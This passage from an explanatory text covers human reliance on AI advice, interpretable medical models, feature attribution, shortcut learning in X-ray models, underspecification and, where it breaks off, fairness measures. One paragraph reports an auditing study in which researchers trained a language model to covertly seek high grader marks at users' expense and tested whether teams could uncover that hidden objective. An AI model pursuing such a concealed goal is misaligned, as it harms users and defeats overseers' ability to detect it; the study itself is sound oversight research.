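Bansal and colleagues therefore used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by an expert for the LSAT questions.

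On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 per cent. They scored 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. The one-point difference could easily be chance. On the other two tasks too, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their results.

The explanations did change what people decided. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. On book reviews, however, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI fail on easy cases and may have stopped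 relying on it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Even so, on beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw an expert-written version of this evidence called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. A hospital that chose software by asking doctors which version they found most helpful could pay for explanations that don't improve diagnosis.

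### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people don't use explanations to catch errors because of the effort involved. Reading an argument about an LSAT question takes roughly as much effort as answering the question, while accepting the AI's answer takes almost none, so people often accept it. According to this theory, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out.

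Five experiments with 731 online participants tested the theory. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent. The basic explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could see the mistake.

- On a large maze of 50 by 50 squares, the drawn route reduced over-reliance. On small and medium mazes it made no clear difference.
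- The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, even on large mazes.
- When the line turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

In the fifth experiment, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations of harder mazes. The results mostly fit the theory, except that Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium maze and didn't find one.

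A maze suits the theory unusually well because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Explanations of diagnoses and loan decisions rarely prove that the decision is right. A doctor who learns that the software relied on a shadow in the left lung still has to decide what the shadow is, which may be most of the work. The researchers also made sure that their explanations exposed the AI's mistakes, whereas a post hoc explanation of a real model may hide them.

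### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would recognise a bad reason in a realistic medical task. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

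Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an old patient's low bone density.

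| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' scores by 11 points, far more than the ordinary model raised them, and the heatmap didn't reliably reduce that loss. With a biased model, clinicians who saw the heatmap scored 2.3 points higher than those who didn't, but the uncertainty runs from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher. Even a 7.2-point gain would undo only part of the loss.

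The heatmaps in this experiment contained the clue that clinicians needed, but most seem not to have used it. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. When a heatmap highlights a bone, the clinician must realise that the colour marks what the model relied on, that bone has nothing to do with pneumonia, and that the model may be using bone density as a sign of age, which is much harder than noticing a line through a wall.

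Heatmaps also add little when nobody has sabotaged the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent on their own and 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5 per cent, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

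### Fluent explanations and probabilities

Language models can now produce explanations in ordinary prose, which people find easier to read than a heatmap. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on Israeli university students, some of whom solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes.

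In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent but not their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of one to five. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 49 per cent.

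The next two experiments, one with the visual puzzles and the other with LSAT questions, used separate groups of 20 students. Each student answered ten difficult questions, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it. For example, students who saw fluent explanations of the puzzles were right on 84 per cent of the questions the AI got right and 16 per cent of those it got wrong, or 57 per cent overall.

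| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
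| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students with probabilities caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as students with fluent explanations. This is not strong evidence that fluency hides mistakes, because each percentage comes from only 80 answers by 20 people. When Cohen and colleagues compared all the forms of support, the differences in errors caught were not significant (p = .055). If the form of support made no difference, gaps at least this large would still turn up about one time in 18. The AI systems also differed. The explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network.

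Even if the difference is real, probabilities wouldn't always be the better support. Students with fluent explanations followed right answers more often, which helps more as the AI improves and gives more right answers. If the students kept behaving in the same way, the two groups would be equally accurate with an AI that was right about 72 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, students with explanations would be right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for students with probabilities. But the students with explanations would still miss most of the AI's errors, which may matter more than average accuracy if the errors are dangerous.

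The language model's explanations clearly did best on the LSAT questions. Students who saw them followed more of the AI's right answers and caught more of its wrong ones, as a good remedy requires. They also scored higher than the AI, which got 60 per cent. But they still missed more than half of its errors, and the experiment had no group of students working without the AI, so it can't establish synergy.

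Cohen and colleagues think that prose may suit the LSAT because the question and the explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them directly. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to translate the explanation back into shapes. This would fit the theory about the effort of checking, but the two experiments also differed in their AI systems and the quality of the explanations. Probabilities may have failed on the LSAT because the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A loan officer could run into the same problem with any overconfident model.

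### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the machine's answer acts as an anchor, the simplest remedy is to have people write down their own answer first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this kind of remedy in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using AI advice about photographs of food. They called their designs cognitive forcing functions because each one interrupts people who would quickly accept the advice. One design asked people to decide before seeing the AI's decision, and another made them wait for the advice.

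According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow right advice. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which makes such designs harder to sell.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judging first under harder conditions, with an AI that gradually broke down. They asked 48 people, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Only 11 were experienced doctors. All the participants had read that the system was 96 per cent accurate. In fact, its suggestions were right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last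 ten. For the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound also came from different recordings.

Half the participants saw the AI's suggestion before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. Across both groups, accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, and judging first didn't prevent this. In the last block, people who judged first got 52 per cent of their final answers right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the suggestion first. Each group had 24 people, so somebody should repeat the study before hospitals act on this difference, but the result doesn't support judging first.

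The researchers could also see how the advice affected the group that judged first, because they had that group's unaided answers. Those answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so participants were giving up right answers for wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the system did. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse, though 18 reported lower reliability when asked directly whether anything had changed.

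It was reasonable for the participants to defer to the system, given what they had read. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each recording and is right 80 per cent of the time. She believes that the system is right 96 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, she should expect the system to be right about six times in seven. But she should also expect to disagree with it on only about two recordings in ten. If the system is always wrong, she will disagree with it on about eight in ten. She could therefore detect the failure from the number of disagreements, though not from any single one, but people busy with one recording after another are unlikely to keep count.

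The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' data also answered first, and those who fell short of synergy had mostly rejected good advice. In the heart-sound experiment, participants accepted too much bad advice. So answering first doesn't by itself make people stubborn or deferential. The claimed accuracy of 96 per cent and the participants' modest view of their own skill at listening to hearts, which they rated three out of five on average, may both explain some of the deference.

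### Advice only where the person is likely to err

A hospital could also show advice less often. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess study a recommendation much as medical researchers study a drug, by asking how it changes the decision. Its effect depends on what the person would have decided without it and whether she follows it, so the most accurate recommendations are not necessarily the most useful. They compared recommendation algorithms in an online experiment that simulated hiring, and argue that their approach helps explain which algorithms worked better.

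In an invented example, a loan officer decides 200 simple applications and 200 difficult ones. The software is right about 80 per cent of each kind, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. When they disagree, she follows the software in half of the cases.

| | 200 simple cases | 200 difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right alone | 190 | 120 |
| Her errors that the advice corrects | 4 | 32 |
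| Her right answers that the advice spoils | 19 | 12 |
| Net effect of advice | −15 | +20 |

The officer gets 20 more decisions right if the bank shows her advice only on difficult cases, compared with five more if it shows advice on every case. The bank doesn't need a better model to get the larger gain, but it does need records of where she tends to go wrong.

Cohen and colleagues calculated how a related rule would have performed on their visual puzzles. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its most probable option is well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. But this is a calculation from answers that students had already given, and the rule lets the AI decide the confident cases, whereas under selective advice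 the person would still decide every case.

Selective advice can lead people to treat the absence of a warning as approval. A doctor who sees alerts on some prescriptions may check the others less carefully and miss an error that the software also missed. Wrong alerts are harmful too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which they led to more prescribing errors overall. A hospital that tries selective advice therefore has to measure errors in cases with and without advice.

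### Skill and attention over time

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour or two per person, too short to show how years of advice affect someone's own ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such an effect at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to mark possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28 per cent of patients before and about 22 per cent after.

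A fall of six percentage points would be serious, but the study was observational. Endoscopists were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the patients, the workload or something else at the centres may have changed at the same time. The result is a good reason to run a controlled study, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose.

An endoscopist can correct the software only if she can recognise a growth it has missed or healthy tissue it has marked by mistake. If endoscopists do lose skill when they stop practising, they will make fewer of these corrections, and nobody may notice until the software fails or is unavailable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time. So it may be worth doing regularly, even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

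Keeping people attentive is harder. Hospitals often count on the doctor to catch the software's errors, and some laws require human oversight. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for effective oversight. The doctor with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. Their participants fell short of the first standard while the system was working well, and of the second once it began to break down.

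Software that carries out a whole task adds to the work of checking. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders tests, drafts letters and updates records, and a nurse has to approve each of its 200 steps a day. At 30 seconds a step, she spends an hour and forty minutes a day approving steps that are nearly all harmless. If she approves only the finished work, she has to reconstruct what the agent did, which may again take as much effort as doing the task.

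Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for catching malfunctions, since they can monitor a system across many patients and doctors. A computer can easily count how often doctors disagree with the software each week and raise an alarm when that number jumps.

Airport screening systems make up for officers' lack of practice by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag, then telling the officer whether she caught it. A hospital could similarly add known errors to its software's output, as long as it reveals each one before anyone treats the patient.

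## Why must engineers understand a model that passes its tests?

Before a bank or a hospital uses a model, engineers test it on past cases that they kept back while building it. A high score is real evidence that the model works. The argument for asking more of the model has four steps:

1. A test score measures how well the model agrees with past records.
2. A model can agree with those records for reasons that won't hold when people use it.
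3. The score doesn't reveal which reasons the model relied on.
4. Someone therefore has to look inside the model, or probe it with cases chosen to expose its reasons.

Engineers are better placed than clinicians to detect a model's biases. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. Engineers can also compare thousands of cases before anyone relies on the model.

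Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 loans, and its engineers fit a model to 8,000 of them and test it on the other 2,000. Testing on separate loans stops the model from scoring well by memorising its cases, but all 10,000 loans came from the same branches under the same lending rules. If the bank lent to self-employed people only when a relative guaranteed the loan, and the records don't mention guarantors, self-employed borrowers will look unusually safe in both sets. A model that favours them will pass the test, then do badly if the bank stops asking for guarantees.

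### A model that counted asthma as good news

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

The most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations nobody could follow. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

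The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces a list of readable rules. One rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, yet the rule described the records correctly. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

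Some invented figures show why acting on the rule would be dangerous. Suppose that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall. Of those with asthma, 6 in 100 die after intensive care, but 25 in 100 would die if sent home. The records contain only the lower death rate, so a model fitted to them places patients with asthma among the safest. A hospital that followed the model would send these patients home, withdrawing the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

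Testing the model on held-back patients couldn't have caught this mistake, because the held-back patients with asthma had gone to intensive care too. If engineers corrected the model so that asthma raised the risk, it would match the records less well and its test score would probably fall.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one number.

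The network was never used to decide anyone's treatment, so it harmed no patients. Nobody looked inside it to confirm that it had learned the asthma pattern, but it is reasonable to infer that it had, since the same pattern appeared in the rules, the logistic regression and a later model.

### One curve for each input

The later model was a generalised additive model, which Caruana and colleagues fitted to one of the old datasets. It contained 14,199 patients, each described by 46 inputs such as age, temperature and blood test results. The model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

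risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Engineers can plot each f with one input as a curve, with the input on the horizontal axis and its effect on the risk score on the vertical axis. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In an additive model, the curve for age can stay flat until 50 and climb steeply after 66.

Some inputs matter in combination, so the model also includes terms for pairs of inputs, which engineers can plot as coloured grids. The fitting method ranked all 1,035 possible pairs and kept the ten most useful. The grid for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, whereas among patients without cancer the risk rises with age.

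A reader can redo the calculation for any patient. The scores are in log odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10 per cent risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other inputs add nothing, the total is at least about −0.85, or a risk of roughly 30 per cent or more.

Caruana and colleagues compared this kind of model with several others on the pneumonia patients and on a newer task, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days.

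| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs was about as accurate as the best opaque model on both tasks, so making it readable sacrificed almost no accuracy. The neural network of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, so it would have been about as accurate too. However, doctors already understood the inputs. A separate curve for each pixel in an X-ray would not be useful, and *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes the strong results as applying to a moderate number of meaningful inputs.

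In the new model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could see this on a graph and delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk, which the researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended investigating before editing the terms.

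Another graph showed that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever compiled the data had entered zero for every normal heart rate. A hospital that entered real heart rates would have been using the model on values missing from its training data. The test score could not reveal this problem because the test patients' records had the same gap.

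### What a readable model can still hide

Engineers can see from a curve what the model does, but they may still have to guess why the curve has that shape. For example, the age curve drops after 100. Weld suggests that doctors may treat patients more aggressively once they reach that age. Caruana and colleagues think the drop probably isn't real, because the data contain very few patients over 95.

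Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Urea and creatinine in the blood both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose they always rise together and kidney failure should add 0.6 to the risk score. The model could add 0.6 for urea and nothing for creatinine, add 0.3 for each, or add 0.9 for urea and subtract 0.3 for creatinine. All three versions would give every patient the same prediction. But in the third, a doctor would see a graph in which high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, appears to lower a patient's risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves can change when engineers add or remove a correlated input and refit the model.

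This also complicates editing the model. If engineers delete the asthma term, some of its effect may remain in the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease. If they remove asthma from the data and refit the model, more of the effect will probably move to those terms. They need to check the edited model's predictions for patients with asthma as well as its graphs. As another remedy, Weld suggests adding the missing information, such as whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. A refitted model would then probably show that asthma itself raises the risk.

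A model can also be too large for anyone to read in full. The model that predicted returns to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues listed the terms that contributed most to each patient's score. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. Such a list lets a doctor follow one prediction, but a faulty curve that rarely reaches the top of any patient's list could go unnoticed for years.

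### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A neural network has no separate curves to plot, but engineers can still estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. This is called feature attribution, and a widely used form of it adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from two inputs, A and B. Engineers work out what it would estimate given neither input, only A, only B, or both.

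| Inputs known | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.16 |
| B only | 0.12 |
| A and B | 0.24 |

The two inputs together raise the risk by 0.14. A's share of that rise depends on the order in which the inputs are added. If A is added first, it raises the risk by 0.06, from 0.10 to 0.16. If A is added after B, it raises the risk by 0.12, from 0.12 to 0.24. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so A receives 0.09. By the same method, B receives the average of 0.02 and 0.08, which is 0.05, and the two shares add up to 0.14.

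For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. v(S) is the model's estimate when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that estimate when i is added to S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and Σ means adding up the results for every possible S. The example has two such sets, the empty set and the set containing only B, and each has a weight of one half.

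With 46 inputs, there would be about 70 trillion sets to evaluate, so software normally estimates the shares from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model. Most models can't run with a blank input, so engineers also have to decide how to represent an unknown one. They often fill it in with values from other patients, and different choices can give different shares.

It's easy to read too much into these numbers:

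- They are not causes. A correct attribution for the pneumonia network would probably have given asthma a negative share, because the network presumably did lower the risk for asthma. It would have said nothing about whether asthma protects people.
- They don't predict the effect of a change. A's share is 0.09, but the model's estimate falls by 0.12, from 0.24 to 0.12, if A is no longer known.
- They don't describe the whole calculation. A second model might estimate 0.19 from A alone, 0.15 from B alone and 0.24 from both. Its shares are also 0.09 and 0.05, though here each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is known. In the first model, each input matters more when the other is present.

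An engineer who saw that asthma contributed negatively to the model's prediction would at least know to ask a doctor about it. A separate problem is that tools that show these contributions may not describe the model faithfully.

### X-ray models that read the labels

The asthma pattern reflected how hospitals actually treated patients. Some models instead rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the test data but not reliably elsewhere. In 2020, many research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated how such models did this.

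The training images were a likely source of trouble. Many groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their other images from another. Any difference between the two collections, even in the lettering on the images, would then predict the disease perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues built their own models in the same way and trained each on one of two datasets. The first combined 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital before the pandemic with 408 images, mostly from scientific publications. All the COVID-19 cases were among those 408 images. The second dataset looked safer because its images with and without COVID-19 both came from the Valencia region of Spain. They tested each model on new images from its own dataset, then on images from the other one.

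| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over chance when the images came from elsewhere, and the second lost about 60 per cent. Simpler models didn't generalise better. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which suggests that it didn't happen because the COVID-19 patients in publications were more visibly ill.

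The drop showed that something was wrong, so the researchers made heatmaps to find out what. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's corners.

The researchers then tested the suspicion by swapping the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and an image without it. In the image without COVID-19, the swap raised the model's estimated probability of the disease from about one in a million to about one in two. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. The detailed result shows that the model used the markers, but it comes from one pair of images, so it doesn't show how often they decided the answer.

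Testing at another hospital wouldn't catch every shortcut. COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from other patients in both datasets, so a model that relied on position could do well on both without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, though they didn't measure the exact share.

The study examined reconstructions of other groups' models. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers usually published instructions for making a model instead of the model itself. The same instructions can produce different models because training involves chance, so he and Janizek made and audited hundreds of versions. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute images from patients with the disease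 and patients without it, and that clinicians help to identify likely shortcuts.

Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut. It reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection put together by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. But one of those three was the source of the Spanish COVID-19 images on which DeGrave and colleagues had trained a model that generalised badly, so a dataset can pass these checks and still contain other shortcuts.

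### Equal scores, different models

In the asthma case, the records led every model towards the same mistake. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines a different problem, which the researchers call underspecification. Often many models fit the records equally well, and chance decides which one the engineers get.

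Researchers trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, usually changing only the random numbers used in training. Fifty such models, trained to recognise everyday objects in pictures, had nearly identical accuracy on the usual test, averaging 75.9 per cent with a typical spread of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a spread of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the clean pictures did little to predict which models would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

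Ten medical models for finding eye disease in retinal photographs also differed little on the standard test, but differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities on images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on images from the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller number didn't seem to explain the larger differences.

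Another set of 15 models predicted kidney injury from hospital records. These records included the times of blood tests, which partly reflect the hospital's schedule rather than the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted all the times in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the models did worse, by widely varying amounts. The researchers also compared two models that differed only in their random numbers. The changes to the records reversed decisions in both, but mostly at different moments or for different patients.

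These results support the third step of the argument more directly than the asthma case does. The engineers couldn't tell from the test scores which of several models relied most on the time of day, because the scores were practically the same.

Correcting a model may not make it less accurate on the test. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without any time data, and it scored just as well on the usual test. So if engineers remove a suspicious input and see no drop in the score, they can't conclude that the original model wasn't using it. Correcting the asthma pattern, however, would probably lower the score, because the pattern was true of the test patients.

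Chance in training also limits how long an explanation stays useful. If a hospital retrains its kidney model, the new version may depend on different patterns even if its score hasn't changed. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating the result of a special test as a fact about one trained model, not the method that produced it.

### Could enough tests make understanding unnecessary?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better with them. On one view, engineers likewise don't need to understand the inner workings of a model that passes enough well-chosen tests, and refusing to use it has a downside. The researchers who rejected the neural network in the 1990s accepted an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86 on one set of patients, which could have meant sending home more people with dangerous pneumonia.

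The tests would have to go beyond held-back records. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test:

- measuring accuracy separately for different groups, such as patients with different skin types;
- testing on data that differ in a known way, such as images from another camera;
- changing one thing about a case and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record would have exposed the pneumonia network's mistake without anyone looking inside it. Such simple tests still work on much larger models. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six leading AI models, including GPT-5, on medical benchmarks, some of which pair questions with images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image. The text of some questions may contain enough clues to answer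 them, in which case a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read scans.

Thinking of the right test is difficult. D'Amour and colleagues found that success on one stress test is often a poor predictor of success on another, and they consider covering the likely failures a major challenge that requires knowledge of the field. An engineer who had never heard of side markers on X-rays would be unlikely to test for them.

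A randomised trial can detect harm that nobody predicted, but only after patients have suffered it, and an average can hide it. If a pneumonia model helped most patients but endangered the few with asthma, the trial could still show fewer deaths overall.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) compared testing a model from outside with having fuller access to it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high marks from the automatic grader used in its training, even where this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not. This is weak evidence because there were only four teams, and the successful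 ones benefited from the training data as well as from looking inside the model. Still, it suggests that access helps most when engineers don't know what they are looking for.

Testing a model is also partly a way of understanding it. Weld proposes that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. An engineer could meet much of the first condition without reading the pneumonia network's calculations, by changing each of its 46 inputs in turn and showing the surprising results to a doctor. But changing one input at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs alone.

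People who agree that engineers need some understanding of a model still disagree about how much. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a medical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and argued that it isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. That rule would exclude most models that read X-rays, since nobody can edit how each input affects their predictions. DeGrave and colleagues ask only that engineers use explanation methods to check what a model relies on before it reaches patients.

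The evidence here fits the weaker demand better. In the X-ray study, nobody had to follow the network's whole calculation. The researchers used heatmaps to work out what to suspect, then confirmed it by swapping the markers.

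## How do engineers check whether a decision system is fair?

A model can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. Engineers look for this by comparing groups, for example women with men or citizens with foreigners. To do so, they need a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures often give conflicting results for the same model.

### Three ways to compare groups

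Suppose a bank's software flags some applicants as unlikely to repay. Once the bank knows who repaid, engineers can sort everyone into four boxes.

| | Did not repay | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

If the letters stand for the number of people in each box, engineers can fill in the table for each group separately and compare the groups in three ways:

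- Equal selection rates means that the software flags the same share of each group, (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Equal error rates means that the software makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of bad borrowers it misses, FN / (FN + TP).
- Equal meaning of a score means that a flag is right equally often in each group. The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV), TP / (TP + FP). If the software gives a score instead of a flag, people with the same score should fail to repay equally often whichever group they belong to.

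An applicant who would have repaid has the most reason to care about the false positive rate. A loan officer wants a score to mean the same thing for every applicant. The selection rate has a practical advantage because engineers can calculate it without knowing whether applicants later repaid.

A public argument arose in 2016 because each side used a different one of these measures. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

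### Why the measures conflict

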